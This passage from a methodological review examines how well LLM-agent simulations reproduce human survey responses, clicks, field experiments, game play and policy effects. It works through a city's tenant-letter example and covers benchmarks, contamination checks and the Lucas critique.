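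The intervention made very little difference to these intentions among human participants, with effects of 0.007 and 0.031 standard deviations. Sonnet's simulated effects were 0.028 and 0.040. The researchers had set a margin of 0.10 in advance and tested four targets, which were the average effect in each experiment and how much the effect varied with participants' initial misjudgment of public opinion. Sonnet passed three of the four tests, but a reference prediction of zero effect passed all four. Two smaller LLMs, Qwen and Gemma, passed the test for the average effect in the American experiment even though their simulated effects had the wrong sign.

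A better test, which a prediction of no effect would fail, is whether simulated people learn from the message. Someone who had guessed that 40% of Americans want action should change their estimate more on reading that the figure is 79% than someone who had guessed 75%. Sonnet's simulated people did this to roughly the right degree. In the American experiment, their slope on prior misjudgement was −0.162, compared with −0.182 for real participants.

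But Sonnet's simulated Americans changed their view of what others think by only 0.065 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.351 for real Americans. The slope can be right even when the average shift is too small, because people who guessed low may still move more than people who guessed high. Shao and colleagues picked out this result after looking at the data, so it is weaker evidence than results for the targets they had registered. Sonnet also recognised the American experiment every time they asked about it, which makes it harder to tell simulation from memory.

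Halving every simulated effect to correct for GPT-4's exaggeration can make another LLM's estimates less accurate. Sonnet's simulated effect was a fifth of the real size, and halving it would have made it a tenth. The correction has to come from tests of the same LLM on the same kind of outcome.

### From survey answers to clicks and behaviour

Survey experiments suit LLMs unusually well, because the LLM receives much the same text and does much the same task as the participants. Clicks on a website are closer to everyday behavior than survey answers are. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), two researchers at Amazon, simulated 67 past marketing tests in which customers had seen different versions of an advertisement. For each test, they built 1,000 agents, each based on a customer who had taken part, and asked whether the agent would click.

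The agents got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. However, the simulated effects were much too large, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. This made the simulation unreliable for the company's decision about whether each new version was worth launching, harmful or too close to call. It agreed with the real test in 41% of cases, compared with 33% expected from guessing, and with a standard error of 6 points the difference could easily be due to chance.

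Hut and Masoero conclude that agents asked to choose respond more decisively than customers do. Attention probably explains part of the difference. An agent always considers the advertisement because the prompt contains little else, while most customers scroll past it. If a new version makes people who notice it 10 percentage points more likely to click, and one customer in ten notices it, the real effect is 1 point and the simulated effect is 10.

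In 16 of the tests, the researchers corrected the agents' answers using the same customers' earlier clicks, and the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. But most of the real effects were small, so a prediction of no effect would also have had a small error. Here too, the corrected error needs to be compared with the error of that prediction.

Hut and Masoero suggest using agents to discard likely failures before a real test. At 70% accuracy, such a filter would also discard some good ideas, and they warn that the losses might be uneven. An advertisement that appeals to customers the agents represent badly might never reach a real test. The city could likewise drop a letter that works for tenants who read little English, because the simulated tenants all read English easily and the letter had no effect on them.

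Field experiments are closest to policy, since they measure what people do in ordinary life, often over months. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers 276 of them from leading economics journals, on topics such as job discrimination, school incentives and health insurance. For each of 1,261 conclusions, GPT-4o was given a description of the experiment and three options: the real conclusion, its opposite, and no relationship. For example, it had to choose whether housing vouchers reduce employment, increase it or make no difference. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it reasoned step by step.

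This is encouraging, but it tests something narrower than a policy simulation. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and guessing only between the two answers other than "no relationship" would be right about half the time if nearly all the published conclusions report an effect. The researchers also removed the numbers from the conclusions, so that "increases income by 30%" became "increases income". Most importantly, GPT-4o did not simulate any people. It forecast each result from a summary of the experiment, as an expert might, so the 78% is not evidence of how a population of agents would have behaved.

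The errors were also hard to spot. Chen and colleagues asked about each conclusion 20 times. GPT-4o was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and almost never right on 18%, so asking again and taking the most common answer would not have corrected the errors on that 18%. The LLMs showed signs of difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the subject and tone of a conclusion explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy for any of them, and under 2% for the most accurate set-up. A commissioner therefore can't tell from the topic alone whether a particular forecast is wrong.

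GPT-4o did best on papers from 2024, after its training data ended. This is evidence against it simply remembering the results, but economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so some drafts may have been in the training data.

For the city, each kind of test covers a different step between the letter and the courtroom. A survey experiment can show whether the letter makes tenants say they would book a session. Counting clicks on the booking link can show whether they start to book. Only a trial that follows tenants for six months can show whether fewer of them end up in court. Errors at an early step carry through to the estimate of court cases prevented. If 60% of simulated tenants attend a session and only 10% of real ones do, the simulation will overstate that number by a factor of six, even if its estimate of how much the session helps those who attend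 is exactly right.

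## Checking what happens when agents interact

Tenants talk to each other. If one warns the neighbours that the city's letter is a scam, fewer may open it, and some may pass the warning on. To simulate this, the city would need agents that influence one another. Comparing each agent's answers with a real person's would then not be enough, because the outcome also depends on how the agents' choices affect each other.

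### Why accurate agents can produce an inaccurate society

Small errors can grow when each round of choices starts from the last one. Suppose 100 tenants believe that the letter is a scam, and each new believer convinces an average of *m* others in the next round, where *m* is 0.9 for real tenants and 1.1 for simulated ones. Round *t* then adds 100 × *m*ᵗ new believers.

| Round | Real tenants newly convinced | Simulated tenants newly convinced |
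|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 110 |
| 5 | 59 | 161 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |

After one round, the simulation's error looks tolerable. By the tenth, the simulation has seven times as many new believers as it should, and the rumour is spreading when it should be dying out. Not every error grows like this. For example, if the city sent out a correction that everyone believed, the rumour would stop both in the simulation and in reality.

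Real neighbours also differ from one another, and a few sceptics can slow a rumour down. Agents that run on the same LLM, however, tend to make the same mistakes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists the lack of variety in agents' behaviour among the main concerns about the method. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) describe one possible consequence in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. In a simulation of Reddit, early likes and dislikes influenced the agents' reactions, as they do with real users, but the agents conformed to them more than people did.

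The result also depends on which agents interact. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly a simulated social network linked like-minded agents and which agents had the most connections. Both choices consistently changed how polarised the network became.

The order in which agents act can affect a simulation's results. Suppose 500 simulated tenants each want one of 100 advice sessions, and the software lets them book from youngest to oldest. The youngest 100 will get every session, and the policy will seem to do nothing for older tenants. Rerunning the simulation with the tenants in random order would show that the booking order caused this result.

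Before dealing with all this, the city can run the simulation again with the agents' conversations switched off. If the result hardly changes, it can leave the conversations out, which makes the simulation simpler and easier to check.

### The SILICA benchmark

Researchers have watched real groups play certain games so often that they know how behaviour usually develops. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces SILICA, which uses five sets of these games to compare groups of LLM agents with published human results. The tests included 9,115 runs across twelve open-weight models (LLMs that anyone can download).

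| Game | What people do | LLMs that did the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ten rounds | Cooperate 20% to 50% of the time | 0 of 12 |
| | Cooperate less as the game goes on | 3 of 12 |
| Public goods, ten rounds | Contribute about 50% in the first round | 8 of 11 |
| | Contribute about 15% in the last round | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum (one player proposes a split, and if the other refuses, both get nothing) | Offer about 40% | 1 of 12 |
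| Dictator (the other player cannot refuse) | Give away about 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Naming (random pairs try to choose the same name) | Settle on one name | 10 of 12 |
| | Switch names once 21% to 25% of the group insists on another | 0 of 7 |

In the remaining game, players ask for between 11 and 20 points and earn a bonus if they ask for exactly one point less than their opponent. This game had no pass mark, but one model, Qwen3-32B, came fairly close to the human pattern of choices.

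The public goods game shows most clearly how a good start can mislead. Four agents each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each of the four, so an agent who contributes *c* earns

20 − c + 0.4 × (total in the pot).

If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 32 points instead of 20. But an agent loses 0.6 points for each point it contributes, whatever the others do. Groups of real people usually contribute about half their points at first and less over time.

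Eight of the eleven LLMs with complete results started within 10 percentage points of the human contribution rate. By the last round, these eight contributed between 48% and 99%, compared with about 15% for people, so checking only the first round would have missed the gap. Across all eleven LLMs, contributions rose in seven, stayed the same in three and fell in one.

A simple hand-written rule did better. When agents matched their contributions to those of others, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much like those of a human group. The comparison somewhat favored the rule, because researchers had derived it from people playing this kind of game. Still, before paying for an LLM society, a builder should compare it with a simple rule.

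SILICA also tested a rule change, which is closer to what a policymaker would want to simulate. Agents could give up one point to take three points away from another agent. In the human experiment used for comparison, this kind of punishment raised contributions. It lowered the agents' final contributions with four of the nine LLMs that had usable results, in one case by 53 percentage points. A city that used one of those four LLMs to test a fine could get even the direction of the fine's effect wrong.

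### Changes that should make no difference

Bin Tareaf also changed how the games were presented without changing their rules. Swapping the order of the two listed actions cut cooperation by 58 percentage points with Qwen3-14B and by 40 with Llama-3.1. Phi-3's agents settled on a name in 90% of runs when the persona was written as a sentence, but in none when it was written as a table.

Most changes of this kind had no detectable effect. Only 8 of 71 comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with 56 of 111 when the change affected the content, such as giving agents a selfish persona. It is reasonable for agents to respond to content, but a builder can't tell in advance which harmless-looking change will also matter. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the same reformatting changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 76 points and another LLM's by 1.

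The naming game shows how easily a researcher can misread such results. With five of the LLMs, each of the first twenty pairs chose matching names. If agents choose name *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that two of them match without any communication is

Σ pᵢ², summed over all the names.

Two agents that choose independently from ten equally likely names will match 10% of the time. If both have the same favourite and pick it 95% of the time, they will match about 90% of the time. Agents that run on the same LLM may therefore seem to have reached agreement by interacting when they only shared a preference from the start.

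Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the agents were not negotiating at all. The transcripts suggested another explanation, that every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, these five LLMs still agreed on a name, but they needed 75 to 129 exchanges instead of 50, the fewest the test could detect. The identical lists had hidden the fact that some negotiation was taking place.

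### What SILICA's grades mean

SILICA grades each claim rather than each LLM:

- An exploratory claim holds for at least one LLM under the standard settings.
- A robust claim also survives most of the changes to presentation and content in at least three families of LLM, and does not reverse when the payoffs change.
- A transferable claim also matches the human result within a margin fixed in advance, and the transcripts suggest that agents got there in the way people do.

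Only the claim that agents settle on a shared name was graded robust. The other claims were graded exploratory, and none was graded transferable. Bin Tareaf concludes that such societies currently support only exploratory claims. For the city, that would mean using simulated conversations to find questions worth asking, but not to rank policies or forecast their effects.

The grades are one researcher's proposal and were not in the analysis plan deposited before the runs. The exploratory grade is also very easy to reach, since one LLM is enough.

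The choice of LLMs is a more serious limitation. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the benchmark did not test the leading commercial models. Only one had special training in reasoning, and it completed only some of the tests. Newer and larger models might do better, but size alone did not guarantee better results. Among the four Qwen3 models, the larger ones chose more like people in the 11–20 game, yet the largest ended the public goods game contributing nothing. The human results are also limited, because they come mostly from university students in Europe, North America and Israel.

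### How researchers have checked their simulations

Few published simulations have been tested in these ways. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, found in a March 2025 search, in which LLM agents interacted to reproduce human social behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on judgments of plausibility, and 15 of those used no other check. Researchers, hired raters or another LLM judged whether the agents seemed believable, or the researchers pointed out a resemblance to a well-known social pattern. About half of the 35 studies included some comparison with objective outside evidence.

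Believability is a poor test because people often can't tell LLM text from human text, and LLM judges tend to favour their own output. It will also become less useful as LLMs write better. Even studies that used real data often checked the wrong thing. If a simulation is about a platform's recommendation algorithm, whether agents share posts as often as real users do matters more than whether their posts read like real ones. One person classified all 35 studies, so the counts are open to some dispute.

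*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that researchers often confuse validating the agents with validating the simulation. To be useful for exploring an untried policy, a simulation must produce its results for the right reasons. Suppose few tenants book an advice session that the city offers by letter. They may distrust the city, or the letter may never have reached them. A simulation based on either explanation can reproduce today's low bookings exactly, but a friendlier letter would help only if the problem is distrust.

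### PolicySim

A recent social media simulation shows that checking individual agents can fall far short of testing a policy. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a network on which a platform could try out interventions before using them on real people. Each agent has a profile based on a real Twitter account and runs on a small LLM that the researchers trained further on real posts. The platform can change which posts it recommends, or how widely it shows an agent's posts. A learning algorithm tries different choices, scores the agents' reactions and favours the choices that score best.

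At the level of posts, the agents chose the same action as real users, such as posting or reposting, 65.6% of the time. Random choices matched 36.1% of the time, and the same LLM without extra training matched 60.6%. Results varied so much between runs that the gain from training could be chance. The agents' posts scored 88 out of 100 for similarity to real ones, but the random baseline scored 74.

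The researchers tracked the average opinion of anti-abortion legislation across the whole network as agents received news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Support fell quickly and then slowly recovered. Huang and colleagues say this mirrors the "expected public opinion trajectory", but they did not compare it with polls. They had also chosen each news item to shift opinion, so the curve partly reflects those choices.

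Huang and colleagues then tested the interventions entirely inside the simulation. The best recommendations raised the share of interactions between agents with opposing views from 4% to 56%, and limiting the exposure of posts cut the spread of misinformation from 40% to 24%. Nobody knows whether real users would react the same way. The researchers could have compared their agents with people in an experiment they cite, in which Christopher Bail's team found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Simulating that experiment would have tested whether the agents respond to opposing views as people do.

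This gap matters more when an algorithm searches for the best intervention. If the city tried 50 letters on simulated tenants and kept the one with the most bookings, that letter would probably have won partly because of errors in the simulation that favoured it. Trying more options increases the chance of picking one that benefits from such errors.

The simulated network was also very sparse, starting with 924 accounts and 302 links between them. Since each link joins two accounts, at least 320 accounts started with no links. Agents could follow others later, and the platform showed them posts by strangers, but such a network is a weak basis for studying how opinions spread among people who know each other.

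### What agents see and what they can do

PolicySim does at least model the platform as well as its users. Li and Tao argue that every social simulation needs this kind of explicit environment, because people's behaviour depends on what they see, what they can do and what happens to them as a result. They divide each round of a simulation into five steps:

1. The environment determines what each agent sees.
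2. A schedule determines which agents can act.
3. Those agents choose their actions.
4. The agents' memories and beliefs change.
5. The environment changes in response, for example when the advice sessions fill up.

An LLM mainly supplies the choices in step 3 and some of the changes in step 4. The builder decides the rest, often without noticing. For instance, if every tenant's prompt mentions the new advice sessions, all the simulated tenants know about them on the first day, while perhaps only a fifth of real tenants would hear of them in the first month. The simulation would then leave out the word of mouth that the city wanted to study.

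Li and Tao answer two objections. The first, which they attribute to Anthis and colleagues, is that sufficiently realistic agents would produce a realistic society. They reply that more realistic agents do not determine who receives which information or how officials enforce a rule. The second is that writing down the environment brings back the rigid assumptions of older models. Li and Tao reply that leaving it out only moves those assumptions into the prompts and software, where they are harder to find.

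That reply is convincing for facts the city knows, such as the number of sessions and its phone line's opening hours, but less helpful for facts nobody has measured, such as which tenants talk to each other. For those, the city can only try several possibilities and see whether its conclusion stays the same.

### Rebuilding a simple model with LLM agents

Adding realistic conversation can also make a model harder to understand. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), explore this problem with the Bass model, which has described the spread of new products since 1969. If *F* is the share of people who have already adopted a product, the share who adopt it in the next period is

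(p + q × F) × (1 − F).

Here *p* is the influence of advertising and *q* is the influence of people who already have the product. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, 1% of people adopt in the first year. Once half have the product, 4.25% of people adopt in the next year ((0.01 + 0.15 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.0425). The city could describe bookings the same way, with *p* for its letter and *q* for recommendations from neighbours.

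Zeng and colleagues, who all work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, imagined replacing this formula with 100 LLM agents who discuss the product. The agents include Novy, a technology enthusiast, and Stony, a cautious traditionalist. This was a thought experiment, and they ran no simulation. At each stage of the design they met a dilemma:

- A step in the model lasts a year, but a conversation lasts minutes. Either one chat has to stand for a year of them, or the builder has to simulate an enormous number of chats.
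- Agents who talk freely may never get to the product. Agents who must discuss it and decide within ten turns are close to following a script.
- A rule such as "adopt after seeing six advertisements" makes the conversations unnecessary. Without rules, the decision depends on an artificial memory that the builder also has to design.
- Stony has to remain cautious but still be able to change over the years. He should not give in because Novy reminds him of an event that never happened.
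- If the product spreads too fast, the builder can't simply lower *q*. The only option may be to rewrite prompts and personas by trial and error.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that LLM agents are poorly suited to explaining how individual choices add up to a social pattern, and better suited to studying conversations themselves, such as negotiations. They ran no simulations, so they can't show how often the dilemmas they describe would spoil a result.

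A builder can partly solve the last dilemma by varying how many of an agent's neighbours have adopted the product and recording how often the agent then adopts it. This gives a simulated equivalent of *q*, which the builder can compare with real data. But the builder could then put that number into the Bass model without simulating any conversations.

### Do older models have the same problems?

Supporters of LLM simulations can reply that critics are holding them to a standard that older agent-based models rarely met. According to Larooij and Törnberg's review, earlier modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, without support from data or theory. Small changes in the starting conditions could change the outcome, and a model with enough adjustable numbers could fit almost anything. Other researchers could seldom replicate the results, and some findings turned out to come from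 software bugs. LLM simulations compare well on one point, since about half of the reviewed studies used objective evidence, while older models often relied on informal arguments about plausibility.

This is a fair defence of exploratory work. Schelling's model is useful for showing one way segregation can arise, even though it cannot show that any particular city became segregated that way. An LLM simulation that reveals a similar possibility is useful in the same way. The defence does little to justify a forecast, because an error in a new model harms the city just as much even if older models made the same error.

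An LLM is also harder to inspect than a rule, and it may be recalling a published experiment rather than simulating one. Its behaviour can become erratic in situations unlike those in its training text, and a new policy may create such a situation.

Cost makes these problems harder to investigate. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 LLM queries. If each query used 100 input tokens (pieces of words) and 100 output tokens, one run would have cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing 16 versions 30 times each would have cost $2,400, which a city could afford. With an LLM fifty times as expensive, the same tests would cost $120,000, and the builder would be tempted to test fewer versions.

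Ye and colleagues recommend matching these tests to the claim. For an exploratory claim, a builder should at least show that the result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or LLM. A claim about why something happens also requires varying the agents' memories, their interactions and the outcome measure. Claims about policy need the most testing, because readers may take a simulated effect for a prediction. The city should also test a simple rule against the LLM. If "believe the rumour once two neighbours do" predicts the spread of past rumours as well as the LLM does, the city should use the rule, because it takes almost no computing power to run again.

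## Judging a policy that has never been tried

If a simulation has correctly predicted how tenants reacted to ten of the city's letters, that is good evidence that it can predict their reaction to an eleventh. It is much weaker evidence that the simulation can predict what would happen if the city paid off the debts of every tenant who receives a court notice, because that plan would give tenants and landlords new reasons to act. A simulation's record on past policies supports its forecast about a new one only if the causes of people's behaviour stay the same under the new policy.

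### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the forecasting models of the time did not meet this condition. Their equations summarised how people had behaved under existing policies, but people change their behaviour when a policy changes. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

Suppose a city plans to pay off the debts of tenants who receive a court notice. Last year 1,000 tenants received one, and each owed $1,500. At that rate, the plan would cost $1.5 million a year. But that count comes from a year when the city didn't pay these debts. Once it does, some tenants will try less hard to avoid a notice, and landlords will file sooner. If notices rise to 1,600, the plan will cost $2.4 million.

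LLM agents have an advantage here over a fixed equation because the analyst can describe the new rule in the prompt and the agents can respond to it. A simulated landlord may well decide to file sooner. But the city's past data can't show whether the number of simulated landlords who do so is realistic.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) states the critique formally. An economy's next state depends on its current state, the government's action and chance, and the government's action follows a rule. A model fitted to data from one period may learn only the combined result of people's responses and the government's rule, without separating the two.

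To see the problem, let *x* be the number of tenants behind on rent and *a* the number of advice sessions. If every two sessions get one tenant out of arrears, and nobody new falls behind, then

arrears next month = x − 0.5a.

The city has been giving sessions to 40% of these tenants, so *a* = 0.4*x* and arrears next month are 0.8*x*. A model fitted to the monthly totals learns that arrears fall by 20% a month. If the city now gives a session to all 1,000 tenants in arrears, the model still predicts that 800 will be in arrears next month, but the true figure is 500. A model fitted to the effect of one session could have predicted 500 under the new rule.

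Even that may not be enough when people look ahead. Tenants who know that a session will always be available may worry less about falling behind, which would change the formula. The analyst then has to work out their behaviour again from their goals and constraints. Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models to do this.

Xu used DSGE models to create artificial economies, trained five statistical models on data from each, and then changed a policy. Under the old policies, the statistical models' typical error was below 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows the errors after five of the changes.

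| Policy change | Error of the five models, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.2 |
| Government spending becomes higher and more persistent | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Unemployment benefits become more generous | 3.3 to 5.7 |
| Government introduces a carbon tax | 4.6 to 6.9 |
| Starting a firm becomes cheaper | 12.9 to 18.9 |

The errors were small when the new policy kept the economy within conditions the models had already seen, and large when it moved the economy outside them. None of the five models was an LLM, and the economies were artificial, so the sizes of the errors don't carry over to simulated tenants. But it still matters whether a policy keeps tenants in a familiar situation, as a reworded letter would, or puts them in a new one, as paying off their debts would.

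When Xu trained the same models on data generated under many policies, the largest errors fell by a factor of ten or more. But those data covered the policies in the test and came from the same DSGE models that supplied the correct answers. An LLM's training text may also cover the policy being tested, since a plan that is new to one city may have a long history in others. This could improve the LLM's forecasts, but it also makes them harder to test.

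### Has the LLM already seen the answer?

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in the two states and found no sign that the increase had reduced employment. Theirs is one of the most discussed results in economics, so it probably appears many times in an LLM's training data.

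This makes the case a tempting but poor backtest, meaning a trial of the simulation on a past policy whose result is known. Suppose simulated restaurant managers in New Jersey raise pay and keep their staff. The raises don't show that the simulation is realistic, because the law requires them. If the builder runs the simulation again without the minimum wage increase and pay stays flat, the managers are at least responding to the rule, but their staffing decisions may still be unrealistic. Employment is the outcome policymakers most want to know about, but it is also the one the LLM is most likely to remember from its training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

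One test is to compare a simulation's predictions with results published after the LLM's training data ended, as Ashokkumar's team did with GPT-4. This helps, but a builder can't assume from a cutoff date that the LLM hasn't seen the results. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked several LLMs about six policy outcomes from 2023 or later. A version of GPT-3.5 with a training cutoff of September 2021 got four right, though some of these may have been good guesses. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) adds that a new survey often repeats questions whose earlier results are public. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, finds that telling an LLM to ignore everything after a certain date is unreliable, and recommends LLMs with published weights or documented training data.

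A recognition probe asks the LLM which study it is looking at. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Qwen-3 identified the underlying experiment 53.1% of the time when given the instructions from earlier simulations. Recognition doesn't prove that the LLM is copying the result. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two LLMs usually recognised the trust game, in which one player sends money to another hoping to get some back, but neither reproduced how people play it. On a well-known question about whether a harmful side effect was intentional, one LLM recognised the study every time and the other only 5% of the time, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly.

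A model's failure to recognise a study is also weak evidence that it hasn't seen the results. In *Marginal Fidelity*, three LLMs declined all 180 requests to recall published survey figures when they were allowed to answer "unknown". When the researchers pressed two of them to recall the figures anyway, their estimates became more accurate by 0.5 and 1.6 points, so they may have retained some information about the results.

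A more informative test changes the content and checks whether the effect survives. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors all give the same wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants go along with them. The LLM gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the task looked routine, but followed it 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Bose then told the LLMs to be agreeable, named the experiment again, and replaced the lines with invented symbols. Conformity fell from 46% to 4% with Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that the model had been recalling the famous version. With gpt-oss-120B, it fell only from 97% to 86%.

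The builder can also change the situation so that the correct answer should change, as SILICA does with the payoffs in its games. In the New Jersey case, the builder could invent two states and double the minimum wage instead of raising it by 19%. If the simulated managers still keep all their staff, they may be repeating a famous conclusion instead of considering their costs.

### Three explanations for one result

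Even a simulation that passes these tests can be right for the wrong reasons. The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* argues that three different processes can produce the same output. Suppose a letter raises bookings among simulated tenants by 6 points, as it did among real ones.

| Possible source of the 6 points | A change that should reduce the effect |
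|---|---|
| Recall: the LLM has read that reminder letters work | Describe an invented kind of offer |
| Obedience: the prompt hints that a sensible tenant would book | Reword the prompt neutrally |
| Interaction: tenants recommend the session to one another | Stop the tenants' conversations |

All three explanations predict 6 points, so the match with real tenants can't show which one is correct. Which one is correct matters as soon as the policy changes. If the city wants to save money by writing to one tenant in each building and relying on word of mouth, it has reason to expect success only if the third explanation is correct.

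The changes in the right-hand column follow *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), which interferes with the suspected cause and measures what happens. The record of the run should also show recommendations coming before bookings. These tests don't separate the explanations perfectly. The LLM's training data may include the claim that people follow their neighbours' advice, in which case the interaction is itself partly recalled. A badly flawed model of individuals can also produce plausible totals, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns, and such flaws are harder to find in an LLM than in hand-written rules.

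The prompt can also change who the simulated people are, which *The Illusion of Intervention* calls "user drift". In ordinary text, people who receive debt advice tend to be in serious trouble, so a prompt that mentions an advice session may make the LLM play a poorer or more anxious tenant than it otherwise would. The simulated effect then mixes the effect of the session with existing differences between the two groups, even though the researcher decided who got the session. A simple check is to ask the tenants in both conditions about things the session could not have changed, such as last year's income. Their answers should be the same on average.

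### When a forecast needs no mechanism

A good reply to all this is that people use forecasts every day without knowing why they work, so if a simulation has been right about the last 40 letters, the city can use it for the next one. The position paper accepts much of this, allowing simulations to produce forecasts and hypotheses and objecting only to treating them as a substitute for evidence from people. *Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction, since its one condition for a valid prediction exercise is that the test data have not leaked into the LLM's training.

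The reply holds when the new case resembles the past cases in the record, the LLM could not have known the results of those cases, and the city only wants to know what will happen. To redesign a failing policy, officials also need to know why it fails. When a policy is unlike any in the record, the record alone gives no reason to trust the forecast.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) show how to extend a record to new situations. They defined a population of 883,320 new games, so that no published results could exist for them, and built agents using human data from a few related games. They then drew 1,500 of the new games at random and had people play them. On average, the agents predicted people's first moves better than both standard game theory and the same LLM without this preparation.

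Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the result also applies to the rest of the 883,320. A city could do the same by listing several hundred combinations of letter, deadline and discount and testing a random 30 on real tenants. That would show how far to trust the simulation on the others, but not on paying off debts, which isn't on the list. The games also measured only first moves under rules that everyone could read, whereas tenants and landlords would have months to learn how a new policy works and how to take advantage of it.

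### Simulated actors against the policy record

Le and colleagues instead compare simulated actors with what happened after real policies. Their benchmark, GPS-Bench, contains 1,233 laws, rules and proposals about AI. For each one, an LLM predicts whether it will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor (such as chipmakers, regulators and consumers) it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. In the main tests, the correct answers come from official records and human annotators, and the policies date from 2024 or later.

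The benchmark also tests whether simulating the actors separately helps. In one version, a single LLM query covers the whole policy and all the actors. In the others, a separate agent answers for each actor, with or without hearing from the other agents. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a version finds more of the right cases and adds fewer wrong ones.

| Method | Who is affected | Helped or harmed |
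|---|---|---|
| One query about all actors | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Separate agents | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Agents see the others' answers and revise once | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Agents exchange messages for three rounds | Not reported | 0.70 |

The single query did best. Agents who considered only their own interests claimed far too often that a policy affected them. Exchanging messages made up some of the shortfall on the second question, but in longer runs of up to 20 rounds the agents did no better than if they had not communicated. A commissioner who only wants a forecast should therefore ask for the single query as a baseline before paying for a simulated society.

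The best uncontaminated score for predicting whether a policy would pass was 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, but knowing only the policy's jurisdiction gives 0.86. Le and colleagues set aside a score of 0.96 from the multi-agent version because of contamination. In a separate test on American bills, two LLMs that saw only the titles scored 0.51 and 0.55.

The researchers had planned a fully leak-free test but found too few cases. A bill that passes has a known passage date, but one that fails may not count as dead until the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. For a small but much cleaner test, they have instead stored 68 forecasts about pending measures, which they will score after the current US Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

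GPS-Bench also contains a clear example of agents doing what the prompt tells them. Thirteen agents representing governments and companies negotiated over the 2022 American chip export controls. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which joined an American actor with a Chinese one. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. An analyst who saw only the second run might have told a minister that a deal was achievable.

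### The LLM Economist

Taxes are a natural subject for the Lucas critique because people change how much they work and report when rates change. A standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best marginal tax rate as

(1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e).

*G* is the value society places on extra income for people above that income level, *a* describes how incomes are spread at the top, and *e* is the elasticity, which measures how strongly taxable income responds to the tax. With *G* = 0 and *a* = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a rate of 73%, and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 57%. If the elasticity changes with the tax, an estimate made under the old tax gives the wrong rate.

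In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) try to avoid fixing the elasticity in advance. Their simulation has 100 workers, with incomes and personas based on American census data, who choose how many hours to work. An LLM planner sets the tax rates, the workers adjust, and the planner revises the rates based on the resulting welfare. With seven tax brackets, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93% compared with actual US federal rates. A systematic search over variations in the rates raised it by 114%.

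These are gains in the simulation's own measure of welfare. Karten and colleagues chose how much each worker's welfare counts, and set a penalty for workers whom the LLM judges to be dissatisfied with their taxes. They did not check whether the simulated workers change their hours as real people do. Some of the changes in hours come directly from the prompts, one of which tells a worker that they need to work more because working less reduced their welfare. Skills never change, and a single small LLM plays everyone. If the simulated workers respond half as strongly to taxes as real ones, the planner will set rates too high, just as the formula would.

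Karten and colleagues also claim that their simulation "mitigates the Lucas critique". In some runs the workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner, so the tax rules evolve with the economy. This doesn't answer the critique, which is about whether people's responses stay the same when the rules change. A better defence is that the simulated workers choose their hours again after every reform instead of following an elasticity estimated under the old rules. That removes one source of error, but their new choices may still be unrealistic.

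Such workers are also limited in how they can adapt. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) notes that the LLM in this kind of system stays fixed, so agents don't acquire lasting new skills or strategies. The workers can only change their hours, whereas real taxpayers hire accountants, who invent ways to avoid a new tax and sell them to others.

### Bounds, rival models and staged pilots

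Some limits on a new policy's effect need no simulation at all. Suppose the city pays $60 for every tenant it offers a session, whether or not they attend, so that it still needs to prevent 3 court cases per 100 tenants. The session can help only those who attend and would otherwise have gone to court, so

largest possible effect = share who attend × share of attendees who would otherwise go to court.

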